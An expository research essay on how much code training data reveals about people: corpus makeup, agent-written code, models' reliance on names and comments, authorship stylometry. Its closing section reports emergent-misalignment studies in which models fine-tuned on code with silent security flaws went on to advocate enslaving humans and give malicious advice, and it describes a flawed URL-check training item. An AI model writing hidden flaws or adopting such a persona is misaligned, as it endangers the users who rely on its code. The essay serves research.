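In open code corpora, the share has fallen. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Name of the Stack v2*, describe the data for StarCoder's successor, StarCoder2. Its largest model learned from 913 billion distinct tokens, the fragments of text that models read. Issues supplied 1.2% of them and pull requests, in which someone asks a project to accept a change, supplied 2.1%. StarCoder's 7.1% had covered discussions of both kinds, so the share roughly halved. (The comparison is rough because the older figure measures bytes instead of tokens, and the newer one includes the code under discussion.)

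A pull request in StarCoder2's data can include the proposed change, the reviewers' verdicts, comments on particular lines, replies to those comments and the revised code. Lozhkov and colleagues removed pull requests that nobody had approved or merged. The training data therefore contains plenty of disagreement, but people had resolved most of it.

Other prose became more prominent in StarCoder2's training data. The largest model's repository data included 244 gigabytes of Markdown, more than any programming language, because the developers expected Markdown to contain documentation and chose not to cut it. They also trained all the StarCoder2 models on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and the two larger ones on Wikipedia and scientific papers as well. Text from outside repositories made up about 7% of the largest model's data, so StarCoder2 isn't strictly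 a code-only model.

The Stack v3 came out in 2026, and its training version has about 4.9 trillion tokens from public repositories as of August 2025. Hugging Face left out issues, pull requests and change history, keeping only a few totals, such as the number of open issues. This makes the corpus a better starting point than StarCoder's data for avoiding human discussion, although it still contains comments, names and documentation.

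Many developers get the discussion elsewhere. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes training on 74 million commits, or about 100 billion tokens. The model was given a commit message and some of the project's files and had to predict the change, so it was learning to turn a person's stated intention into code. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) drew 68.6 billion tokens from about 10 million pull requests, and *OctoLong* (2026) included 2.3 million samples of issue and pull-request discussions. Both projects used this material for mid-training, which continues the training of an existing model. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026) links issues to pull requests, so that a description of a bug is paired with the change that fixed it.

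These projects use a great deal of human discussion, but their data mixes differ too much to show a trend in its overall share.

### How much public code AI systems write

Some authors in these records are now AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as fixing a bug. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that GitHub counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that began with an agent's first draft. That was over 40% of the total, up from 17% in March.

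Counts from outside GitHub are mostly lower. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents, samples pull requests and looks for public signs of an agent. *Agent Trends* (2026) gives a share of 32.5% in late September. *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found signs in 21% of 1,805 recent requests at the start of November, and Amplifying (2026) found them in 17.8% of 1,990 a month later. Agents' real share probably did not fall by nearly half in two months. Small samples of the latest requests may vary widely, and they miss agents that leave no public sign.

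AI systems made a smaller share of commits, roughly 5% of the public total on GitHub in March 2026, according to AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026). In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched an index of more than 180 million repositories. Among projects with at least one commit they could attribute to AI, the AI share of commits, excluding conventional bots, rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026.

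The true share is probably higher, because agents are easy to miss. Khosravani and Mockus identified 850,157 commits by Anthropic's agent Claude Code in an earlier snapshot, and a search for the agent's account would have found only 3.3% of them. Another agent, Cursor, left no detectable trace in commits, though it opened tens of thousands of pull requests. Some projects also combine a pull request's commits into one when they accept it, which erases the agent's name.

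Judging authorship from the code itself has not worked any better. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) ran several detectors on repositories from 2021 to 2025. In active repositories, the amount of code flagged as AI-written fell over time, while the amount of flagged comments stayed about the same. Since programmers were adopting AI tools throughout this period, the detectors were probably missing the output of newer models.

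By the best estimate, agents were starting between a fifth and two fifths of new pull requests by late 2026. Their share of all public code must be much smaller, since most repositories contain years of older work, and people may rewrite an agent's draft before accepting it. The Stack v3 ends in August 2025, before most of the growth in agent pull requests. Even so, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a commentary on its release, the dataset probably includes substantial amounts of AI-written code, so future models will learn partly from the output of today's.

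### Second-hand information about people

AI-written code makes individual programmers harder to tell apart. In the earlier example, two schools of programmers used underscores at rates of 80% and 20%, so one name provided 0.28 bits of information about its author's school. If they wrote through an agent that followed its user's habit three times out of four and otherwise picked a style at random, the rates would become 72.5% and 27.5%, and a name would provide only 0.15 bits. If the agent always used its own style, a name would provide no information about the school.

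But the agent's own style also came from people. If it always writes `i = i+1`, its code contains no information about which user asked for it, but a model trained on that code still learns the preference that Casalnuovo and colleagues found among human readers.

An AI system can't pass on more about people than it got from its training data and its users. This limit isn't very reassuring, because the leading coding agents run on general models, not models trained only on code. Asked for a payroll program, such an agent might add parental leave without being told to, because it has read so much about families. A code-only model trained on that program would then learn something about people that no programmer had put in a repository. AI-written code could therefore contain less about individual programmers than human-written code does, but more about people in general.

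Users' requests can also add human information to a corpus, since users tell agents things that were never in the training data. Many repositories now store some of these requests permanently in instruction files, which tell agents how the project's members want things done. Khosravani and Mockus found none of Claude's configuration files, which include the instruction file CLAUDE.md, in their snapshot from December 2024, but by April 2026 such files were in 21,078 projects. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) counted about 460,000 commits that touched instruction files for various agents. Agents may well have drafted some of this text, but much of it presumably records preferences that a team would once have passed on in conversation. Because instruction files are stored alongside the source code, leaving out issues and pull requests doesn't remove them from a corpus.

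## How far code models depend on names and comments

Removing every issue, commit message and instruction file from a corpus would still leave the names and comments inside the code. How much these matter depends partly on whether models use them. Researchers can test this by rewriting a program so that it looks different but behaves the same, then checking whether a model does worse on the new version.

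### Why code is so predictable

Casalnuovo and colleagues describe code as having a formal channel, which programmers use to tell a machine what to do, and a natural channel, which they use to explain the code to other programmers. The same text carries both. In the shop's line `overtime = max(0, hours - 40)`, the 40 affects what the machine computes, while the name `overtime` helps people understand the result.

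People are slower than machines at working out what a program does, and they make more mistakes. It therefore helps to write code the way they expect, even when other forms would be equivalent. Casalnuovo and colleagues compare this to English speakers preferring "bread and butter" to "butter and bread".

These habits make code easy to predict. Hindle and colleagues reported in *On the Naturalness of Software* (2012) that code is repetitive enough for simple language models to predict it well. Predictability is usually measured by surprisal, which is −log₂ p bits if the model gave probability p to the symbol that came next. A probability of 1/2 gives one bit, and 1/16 gives four. According to Casalnuovo and colleagues, average surprisal is 3 to 4 bits lower for Java than for English, so a model typically gives the right symbol 8 to 16 times as much probability in Java. This is surprising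 because programmers keep inventing names, which usually gives code a larger vocabulary than English.

The stricter grammar of programming languages does not seem to explain the gap in predictability between code and English. Earlier work by Casalnuovo's group deleted keywords, operators and punctuation from code, and small grammatical words such as prepositions and pronouns from English. If grammar were the reason, the gap should have shrunk, but it grew from 2–5 bits to 4–8, depending on the model.

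That result shows that grammar alone doesn't explain why code is predictable, but another reason could be that many programs do similar things. The group's later experiments are better evidence of habit because they rewrote expressions without changing their meaning. Language models still generally assigned higher probability to the originals, and human readers tended to prefer the forms that the models rated more probable. The choices in a program's text that don't affect its behaviour are therefore far from random, and learning their patterns helps a model predict code.

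### What happens when the names change

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, asked four general models to summarise programs before and after renaming. Some programs came from ClassEval, a benchmark of realistic Python classes (a class is a bundle of related data and functions). Others came from LiveCodeBench, which contains solutions to programming-contest problems. GPT-4o graded the summaries out of 100:

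| Model | ClassEval, original | ClassEval, renamed | LiveCodeBench, original | LiveCodeBench, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

One of the ClassEval programs plays Minesweeper. GPT-4o recognised the game from the original code, but after the renaming it only described, line by line, how the program updated a grid. Renaming removed less information from the contest programs, because their variable names were typically about two characters long, compared with about eight in ClassEval. The purpose of a contest program is also often clear from its algorithm.

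As with the shop's payroll function, the names in ClassEval held part of the answer, and the researchers removed them. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean the models failed to understand the code.

Predicting a program's output is a fairer test, because the names don't affect it. For this, Le and colleagues used 37 of the more complicated ClassEval programs and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and renamed things in four ways. They tried numbered placeholders such as `var1`, strings of characters that look alike, terms from unrelated fields such as medicine, and names that suggest the wrong behaviour, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers up. On LiveCodeBench, the models predicted this percentage of outputs correctly:

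| Model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alikes | Unrelated terms | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Look-alike strings hurt every model more than misleading names did, which suggests that the models don't simply take names at face value. The look-alikes probably did more harm because variables that differ by one character are hard to keep track of, a difficulty that has little to do with human meaning. The placeholders therefore give a cleaner estimate of how much the models lose without meaningful names. The loss ranges from under one point for DeepSeek V3 to about 15 for Llama 4 Maverick.

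The ClassEval results were more mixed. With placeholders, GPT-4o fell from 76.6% to 70.2%, while Llama 4 Maverick rose from 81.1% to 83.4%. Small differences mean little here because the test used only 37 programs, so each one is worth nearly three points.

Le and colleagues suspected that familiar names helped models recall answers from their training data. They changed the programs' inputs so that the correct outputs also changed, then counted how often a model still gave the old output. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did so 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike names and twice with misleading names. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3. So some of the models' apparent skill at predicting program outputs was recall of published examples, prompted by the names.

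### False comments

Comments can affect models more than names do. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 general models on predicting the output of code without writing out their reasoning first. Replacing names with placeholders lowered accuracy by an average of 8.2 percentage points on LiveCodeBench, but by only 2.4 on CruxEval, a set of short functions that were all called `f` to begin with. False comments about what the code did lowered accuracy by 16.0 and 12.0 points, respectively.

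False comments lowered DeepSeek V3's score on LiveCodeBench from 67.8% to 39.7%. Telling the model to ignore comments raised its score only to 41.8%. When it was allowed to work through the program step by step, it scored 92.1% on clean code, 70.2% with false comments, and 82.1% with false comments and the instruction to ignore them.

Models trained to reason at length did better still. False comments lowered DeepSeek-R1's scores, which had been 95% or higher, by about three points. But when a comment gave a plausible but wrong hint about the program's behaviour, o3-mini at its high reasoning setting fell from 100% to 71.6% on LiveCodeBench, while DeepSeek-R1 lost less than one point.

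These results matter for the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted. If a language model predicts a test's result instead of running the program, a comment can change the prediction without affecting the actual result.

### Stronger models lose less

The models in these studies are now well behind the best ones, and models seem to depend less on surface form as they improve. Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, asked seven general models to translate short programs from four other languages into Python. They disguised the programs in five ways, including renaming, adding code that never runs, and stripping comments and spacing. On average across the disguises, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 92.9% to 90.0%, and Qwen3-Coder-30B's rose from 88.3% to 90.5%. Most weaker models lost more, such as Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which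 fell from 71.8% to 59.6%, but one small reasoning model improved by 13 points.

This result probably understates how much the models relied on human-readable text. The programs solved well-known benchmark problems, and the researchers included the problem's prompt with the code when available. A model that recognises the problem can write a correct Python solution without closely following the disguised program.

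A harder kind of test changes the meaning of familiar words or symbols. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, used the fact that Python lets a program swap the names of its built-in functions:

```
len, print = print, len
```

The Python line `len, print = print, len` swaps two built-in functions, so that `print` measures the length of something and `len` displays it. One study put a swap like this in front of each of 1,000 functions from GitHub, then compared the probability a model gave to a correct continuation with the probability it gave to the usual one, which the swap had made incorrect. Every model tested, including versions of GPT-3, gave the incorrect continuation a higher probability every time. In some families, this preference was stronger in larger models. When chat models were shown both versions and had to choose, OpenAI's,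 including GPT-4, were right less than 4% of the time and Anthropic's 10–18%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

By 2025 the best models could do much better on a similar task. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave general models the complete formal rules of a small language based on C, and asked for the final values of a program's variables. They had already replaced meaningful variable names with random strings. In one version of the rules, common operators exchanged meanings, so that + meant subtraction. In another, unfamiliar symbols from the Caucasian Albanian script replaced the operators and keywords. With one of the two notations they used for the rules, the scores on programs adapted from human-written ones were:

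| Model | Normal rules | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, working step by step | 75% | 3% | 56% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |

Most models did much worse with a familiar symbol that had a new meaning than with a symbol they had hardly ever seen. The plus sign's usual meaning is a human convention too, and most of the models kept applying it after being told the new rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly avoided this on short programs, but on machine-generated programs that were typically about 800 lines long, swapping the symbols' meanings reduced its score from 69% to 26%.

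### Convention without a mind

A program that only counted how often each name goes with each behaviour would also do worse after renaming. It might have learned that functions called `compute_max` usually return the largest number, and renaming would remove that clue. But it wouldn't represent anyone's beliefs or goals. So the drops in performance show that code models depend on human conventions, but not that they represent minds. The drops aren't evidence of an author variable either, because a convention that all programmers share can't distinguish one programmer from another.

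It is also unclear how much of this dependence came from training on code. The models in the renaming, comment and operator tests were all trained on large amounts of ordinary text too, so they could have learned what "overtime" means from newspapers. A model trained only on code might depend on names less, because its training data contains less about the things they refer to, or more, because names and comments make up most of the natural language in that data.

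A good score on renamed code also does not show that a model knows little about human conventions, because models can often recover the missing names. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) reports that language models largely outperform older methods at recovering a program's original names from disguised code. Models can also keep false but plausible names, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when reconstructing code in the case study *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026).

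### Training a model to write as people do

Any model that learns to predict human-written code learns some human conventions. In *NatGen*, Chakraborty, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) made convention an explicit training target. They took code from widely used GitHub projects and automatically rewrote it in ways that developers wouldn't, without changing what it did, then trained a model to restore the original.

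NatGen is a code model trained to recover developer-written code from versions that software has made unnatural. The software can change code in six ways: turn one kind of loop into another, insert code that never runs, swap the two branches of an if-statement and reverse the condition, write `high >= low` for `low <= high`, replace simple statements with confusing shorthand, or rename some of the variables to things like `VAR_1`. Both versions of a program behave identically, so the model has to learn which one a developer would write.

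On programs it had not seen in training, the model restored the original 99% of the time when the change was inserted dead code, but only 40% of the time when it was renaming. This makes sense because logic can show that a block that runs only if `i < i` will never run and is safe to delete, but it can't determine what a programmer called a variable. In the payroll function, replacing `VAR_1` with the original name `overtime` would be fairly easy while `hours` and `weekly_pay` were still there. Without those names, the model would have to connect the number 40 with the working week. Training a model to restore names can therefore teach it about people's lives as well as their coding style.

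The method also had practical benefits. After further training on particular tasks, NatGen matched or beat the best models of its time at writing code from descriptions, translating code and fixing bugs. Even developers who aren't interested in modelling people therefore have a reason to teach models human conventions.

Code models may depend less on layout than on names. In *AI Coders Are Among Us*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) designed a machine-oriented version of Python that removes line breaks, indentation and much of the punctuation that helps human readers, but keeps the names. A small model trained on ordinary Python solved 7.3% of test problems within ten attempts, and 9.1% after further training on the stripped-down version. The gain is about three problems out of 164 and could come from the extra training, but removing the layout did no visible harm.

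### Learning from what programs do

Another approach is to train models on what happens when programs run. Meta's Code World Model (FAIR CodeGen team, *CWM*, 2025) learned partly from execution traces. A trace lists each line as the computer runs it, along with the values of the program's local variables at that point. If the shop's function runs with `hours` at 45 and `rate` at 20, the trace begins with those values. It then shows `overtime` at 5 after the first line, followed by a return value of 1,000. The model learns to predict the trace from the source code.

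Meta's researchers traced more than 120 million Python functions from online sources, using some inputs generated at random and others written by a general model, Llama 3 70B. They also traced the tests in more than 21,000 repository set-ups, and the solutions a Llama model had written for contest problems. Another general model, Qwen3, rewrote traces as explanations in ordinary language, adding about 75 million examples.

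To measure what the traces contributed, the team trained smaller models on different mixtures of data. One column below gives the score for predicting outputs on CruxEval, and the other the score on SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real problems reported in GitHub projects:

| Added training data | Predicting outputs | Fixing reported problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 14.6% |
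| Pull requests | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| Pull requests and traces | 73.9% | 18.4% |

The traces greatly improved the models' ability to predict what a program does, but not their ability to fix reported problems. Pull requests helped with fixing problems but not with prediction. Adding data from AI agents working on bugs in real repositories raised the score for fixing problems to 22.1%. Knowing what code does and knowing what someone wants changed appear to be at least partly separate skills, though the evidence is one set of experiments on fairly small models.

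*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines the finished model's mistakes. The model predicted 85.0% of CruxEval's outputs correctly. Text made up 46% of all outputs but accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The model was right 25% of the time when five text operations were nested, but made no mistakes in 70 programs with five nested operations on numbers, lists and other kinds of data. Rahmani attributes the difference to the way the model splits text into tokens, because the same characters can become different tokens depending on the surrounding text.

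These errors are very different from those that misleading names and comments caused in other models. But they don't show that training on traces removes dependence on names, since CruxEval's functions have uninformative names anyway. The traces also keep the programmer's names, so when a model learns that `overtime` is 5, the word "overtime" still appears in both the source code and the trace.

The Code World Model's training also began with general data rather than traces. The first stage used 8 trillion tokens from mostly English sources, about 30% of which was code. The next stage used another 5 trillion tokens, 30% of which was the same kind of material as in the first stage. The team found this essential for keeping the model's general performance. The result is a general model with unusually good training in what programs do, so it can't show what a model would learn from traces alone.

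People also influenced the final stage, in which the model earned rewards for solving problems. A fix for a reported software problem earned 1 if it passed all the hidden tests. A failed fix earned 0 if its text was close enough to the project's own solution, and −1 otherwise. The developers found that this helped the model locate bugs, but it also meant that, among failed fixes, training favoured those that resembled what the project's programmers had written.

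## Whether code-trained models learn about programmers

Habits that differ between programmers, unlike shared conventions, can show who wrote a program. Stylometry uses such habits to identify or profile authors. Researchers have applied it to prose for over a century and now also apply it to code. It measures how much information about authors the code contains. It is harder to determine whether a model that learns to predict code also learns this information.

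### How much a program reveals about its author

*De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a classifier could identify programmers from their source code. It covered 1,600 programmers, while the largest earlier experiments had covered 46. The C++ programs came from Google Code Jam, an annual contest in which everyone solves the same problems, so the classifier couldn't recognise people by what their programs were for. After training on eight programs per person, averaging 70 lines each, it named the right author about 94% of the time.

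Picking one person out of 1,600 takes about 10.6 bits of information. By Fano's inequality, a classifier that is right 94% of the time must get at least 9.7 bits from the program it examines. Correct solutions to the same problem behave alike, so nearly all of this information comes from how people wrote the programs rather than from what the programs do.

Many of the most useful clues were structural. A parser can turn a program into a syntax tree, which records how its parts fit inside one another. In the shop's line `overtime = max(0, hours - 40)`, the subtraction is inside the call to `max`, which is inside the assignment. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues counted how often particular parts appeared directly inside others. In most cases, these counts alone identified programmers about as well as all the clues together. Changing a program's layout or deleting its comments doesn't affect the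 counts, but changing its names could.

In *When Coding Style Survives Compilation*, Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2015) tested whether programmers can still be identified after a compiler has translated their code into machine instructions. Compiling discards comments, layout and variable names, and may reorganise the rest. The researchers converted the instructions back into something like source code and trained a classifier on the results. It identified the right programmer 96% of the time among 100 contestants in a programming competition, and 83% of the time among 600. On GitHub programs, where reused code makes it less certain who wrote what, it was right 65% of the time among 50 people.

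So stripping names and comments from a corpus would leave much of the evidence of authorship in place, at least for contest programs. Rewriting the code more thoroughly might remove more. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) mentions an attack that edited programs and fooled two well-known classifiers, including the one from 2015, 99% of the time. But fooling a classifier doesn't show that the information is gone, because a better classifier might still find it.

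Classifiers have improved since 2015, largely by starting from language models. In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025) fine-tuned seven code models, training them further to name a program's author. The models were right 96% of the time on average across five collections of contest and GitHub programs, each with 20 to 74 authors. Some of the GitHub accuracy may come from subject matter, since people there work on different projects.

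The models did worse on LeetCode, a site of short programming exercises, where they averaged 67% accuracy among 198 authors. Length made a large difference, and the best model, DeepSeek-Coder, was right half the time on snippets of up to 50 tokens and every time on those between 2,001 and 4,000. Many exercises also have one efficient solution that nearly everyone writes. For example, some of the most frequent mistakes were on an exercise to check whether a number is a power of two.

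Dipongkor and colleagues use the same idea to explain why accuracy averaged 64% for C++ but 94% for C#. They think C++ solutions resemble each other more. But the C++ programs came from 142 people and the C# programs from only four, so a model that had learned who used C# had far fewer candidates to choose from. This makes the comparison weak evidence about the languages themselves.

### Why student code reveals less

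Contest programmers may be unusually easy to recognise. Yemets and Horváth (2026), in *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms*, trained the same classifier on contest programs and on coursework from a technical university. They always tested it on tasks that it hadn't seen that person solve:

| Programs | Authors | Right name | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
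| Contests, most active entrants | 1,000 | 70.7% | 0.10% |
| Contests, about ten solutions each | 1,000 | 11.3% | 0.10% |
| Coursework, fixed tasks | 690 | 0.2% | 0.14% |
| Coursework, open projects | 812 | 0.06% | 0.12% |

Part of the gap comes from the amount of code per person. Accuracy fell from 70.7% to 11.3% when the classifier had only about ten solutions from each contestant, although the two sets of contest programs also came from different archives. The students had submitted only three or four programs each on average, and the classifier could learn from only some of them.

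However, more coursework didn't help much. In companion experiments, going from 5 to 15 files per student raised accuracy only from 4.3% to 7.8%, while going from 5 to 13 solutions per contestant raised it from 53.5% to 93.7%. In groups of 100 people, another classifier identified 94.8% of the contestants and 17.6% of the students.

Yemets and Horváth suggest several reasons why students are harder to identify from their code than contestants, though they didn't test these separately. Beginners have not yet formed habits, and they work from the same templates and examples. Short exercises leave little room for choice. Some students also copy or help each other, so the name on a program may not be its author's. Contestants are often experienced, and many reuse their own routines for reading input and printing results, which makes their programs easy to match. Both 2015 studies likewise found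 skilled programmers easier to identify.

Classifiers can sometimes identify who wrote a piece of coursework. On a Python course with 500 students, the best classifier was right 37% of the time. Public repositories probably fall between contests and classrooms in how easily authors can be identified. Many contributors are experienced and have written a lot of code, but projects have style rules, and several people may edit the same file. There is less evidence about such code than the number of studies suggests. In *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry*, Horváth, Pietriková and Spinellis (2026) reviewed 47 studies and found that the field relied heavily on a few data sets and usually had classifiers choose from a fixed list of authors.

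These results all concern traces, the lowest of the three levels of information about people. The researchers trained their classifiers to identify authors, so the results don't show that a model trained only to predict code learns to recognise authors.

An experiment by Choi and colleagues, which Bisztray and colleagues describe, comes closer. GPT-4 named the right author for 68.7% of programs by 686 people, with one sample of each person's code for comparison and no training specific to the task. GPT-4 is a general model and may have learned to compare styles from prose.

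AI systems also leave traces in code. A classifier built by Bisztray and colleagues was 95.4% accurate at identifying which of five leading models had written a C program.

### Why predicting code can reward guessing about its author

A model can predict code better if it estimates what the programmer is like, because the same person often wrote both the code so far and the code that comes next.

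Suppose a program asks its user for several numbers and should check each one before using it. Half of all authors are careful and omit a given check 10% of the time. The other half are careless and omit it 40% of the time. Before reading any of the program, a model should give the first omission a probability of

0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.25.

Now suppose the first two checks are missing. A careful author omits both with probability 0.10² = 0.01, and a careless author with probability 0.40² = 0.16. The probability that this author is careless is therefore

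0.16 / (0.16 + 0.01) ≈ 0.94,

and the probability that the third check is missing rises to

0.94 × 0.40 + 0.06 × 0.10 ≈ 0.38.

If the third check is missing, a model that still gives this a probability of 0.25 has a surprisal of 2 bits, while one that has updated its estimate has a surprisal of about 1.4 bits. Training lowers surprisal, so it favours the second model. Averaged over both outcomes, the reduction on this check is only about 0.06 bits, but an estimate of carelessness could also help predict error messages, tests and much else in the file.

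The calculation doesn't require the model to represent a person, though. The numbers would be the same if half of all files were written carelessly, perhaps because people were in a hurry and never meant to keep them. A model could learn that a file missing some checks tends to be missing others, without representing the file's author.

The two possibilities imply different model behavior when one person has written more than one file. Suppose the shop's programmer writes careful payroll software at work and sloppy scripts at home, and a model has read the payroll software and part of a script. Adding the information that the same person wrote both should make the model predict somewhat better code in the rest of the script if it tracks people, but shouldn't change its predictions if it tracks only the quality of files.

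A model can learn about people in this way only if its training data indicates which files have the same author. Training data sometimes does, as with the owners' usernames in The Stack v3, but many repositories have several authors. A model that sees each file separately, without such labels, would get little benefit from distinguishing an author from a file.

### Buggy prompts and changed names

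OpenAI tested a related prediction on Codex, a family of models built by further training its general GPT-3 models on public code from GitHub. For *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), researchers wrote a subtly buggy solution to each of 30 programming problems. The bugs were common mistakes, such as counting one step too far, and the faulty programs often ran without an error message. The researchers then showed Codex either three correct solutions or three buggy ones and asked it to solve other problems.

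Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples. Telling it to write correct code despite the earlier bugs helped only a little. The drop in quality was greater in larger models.

The OpenAI researchers thought it unlikely that confusion from the unusual prompts explained much of the result, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen typical bugs. They saw Codex as continuing a document the way its training data would, rather than trying to help the user. On that view, a prompt full of bugs is evidence that more bugs will follow.

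This is the same pattern as in the example of the missing checks. It suggests that Codex estimated something like the quality of the code it was continuing and used that estimate. But the prompt was a single document, so the result can't show whether the estimate was about the document's author or only about the document.

A test of GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant based on Codex, varied the author's name directly. Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, later repeated part of the study that included this test. In the original, researchers asked Copilot to finish a Python function that removes an email address from a database. They changed one thing about the file at a time, and counted how many of the suggestions would let an attacker slip commands into the database:

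| Change to the file | Insecure suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| Names a well-known Python developer as author | 4 of 25 |
| Names the study's lead author | 11 of 24 |
| Uses tabs instead of spaces | 9 of 25 |
| Rewords a comment without changing its meaning | 10 of 25 |
| Adds a secure database function | 0 of 18 |
| Adds an insecure database function | 17 of 18 |

Copilot made slightly fewer insecure suggestions with the well-known developer's name and more with the researcher's. It might have learned that the developer writes good code, but the differences could easily be due to chance, since the test covered two names and one task, with about 25 suggestions for each version. Rewording a comment also had nearly as large an effect as the researcher's name, though the new wording doesn't obviously suggest a worse programmer.

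The quality of the neighbouring code had a much clearer effect. Adding a secure function eliminated the insecure suggestions, and adding an insecure one made nearly all suggestions insecure. Copilot may have copied the pattern of the nearby function without even estimating the file's quality. Majdinasab and colleagues found that the share of insecure Python suggestions fell from 36.54% to 27.25% in a newer version of Copilot. They left out the changes to the prompt, so their replication provides no further evidence about names.

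OpenAI also trained a version of Codex to describe existing functions. One of its descriptions was a remark about having come across the function on the internet, and another was a complaint about a faulty test, along with a denial of having written the solution. The model had learned the kind of remarks programmers make about their own work, but it could repeat them without estimating anything about the author of the function it was describing.

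### Quality labels

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* also suggests labelling training code by quality and then asking the trained model for high-quality code. StarCoder's star counts let a user do a version of this by putting a high star band in front of a file. But a star band describes a project rather than any of the people who wrote it.

DeepMind's AlphaCode, which wrote solutions to programming-contest problems, used labels closer to the task. Its training data marked solutions as correct or incorrect and included each problem's difficulty rating. At test time, the developers asked for correct solutions. Contest sites also rate contestants, but the ratings AlphaCode used were for problems, so it didn't need to represent a contestant's skill to use these labels.

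Such labels show that developers can have a model produce different grades of code on request, but an author variable is more specific. Karvonen's chess experiments showed that a model had learned to estimate players' skill and used the estimate, which is a good standard for identifying an author variable. An equivalent test for code would use programs by many people of known skill, including good and bad work by the same people. It would check whether a code-only model's internal activity reflected the person's usual skill in addition to the quality of the program being processed.

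Fine-tuning a model to recognise skill is a weaker test. Bisztray and colleagues cite work that trained CodeBERT, a small model already trained on code and prose, to sort snippets by the programmer's skill level. Success would show that the snippets contain evidence of skill. But the model could have learned to find that evidence during fine-tuning, so success wouldn't show what it had learned from predicting code.

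### What insecure code taught general models

The best evidence that a model can treat code as a sign of somebody's character comes from experiments by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned chat models on requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

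*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reproduces an item from this kind of training data. A user provides an unfinished template for a script that fetches alerts from a web address. The answer adds a check meant to accept only the company's own addresses. But the check looks only at how an address begins, so an attacker could get past it with a longer address that starts the same way. The answer doesn't mention the flaw.

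After training on about 6,000 examples of this kind, some models advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), roughly 20% of GPT-4o's responses were misaligned, compared with about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which was built for programming, though all of these are general models.

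Betley and colleagues included two controls. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't produce the effect, so training on code wasn't enough by itself. The effect also didn't appear when the answers contained insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The second control is especially informative because its code was just as insecure as the code that did produce the effect. A model that had learned only to write low-quality code should have changed in much the same way in both cases. The answers differed in what they suggested about whoever gave them, since insecure code meets a teacher's request for an example but exposes a user who wanted a working script to a hidden danger.

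A rough calculation shows how code could count as evidence of character. Suppose a chat model initially gives a malicious character a probability of 1 in 10,000. A helpful assistant writes code with a hidden security flaw 1% of the time, and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. Each flaw multiplies the odds of malice over helpfulness by 50, so after three flaws the probability of malice is about 93%. Fine-tuning doesn't carry out this calculation, but it strengthens whatever in the model makes the training answers more probable. If the model can already produce the answers of a malicious character, strengthening that character is one way to fit the data.

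However, the teaching control doesn't always reduce misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared ordinary insecure-code training with the educational version in three runs each. No responses were misaligned before training. Afterward, an average of 3.9% were misaligned with the ordinary version and 7.3% with the educational one. The educational version had the higher misalignment rate in every pair of runs, both at the end and at an earlier checkpoint.

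The uncertainty ranges overlapped widely, and the rates were far below GPT-4o's 20%. The educational runs also gave less coherent answers, so the educational training may have done more general damage. Still, these results make it risky to conclude that models reliably take the user's purpose into account. Betley and colleagues' control supports the character explanation for the models they tested, but that explanation may not hold for other models.

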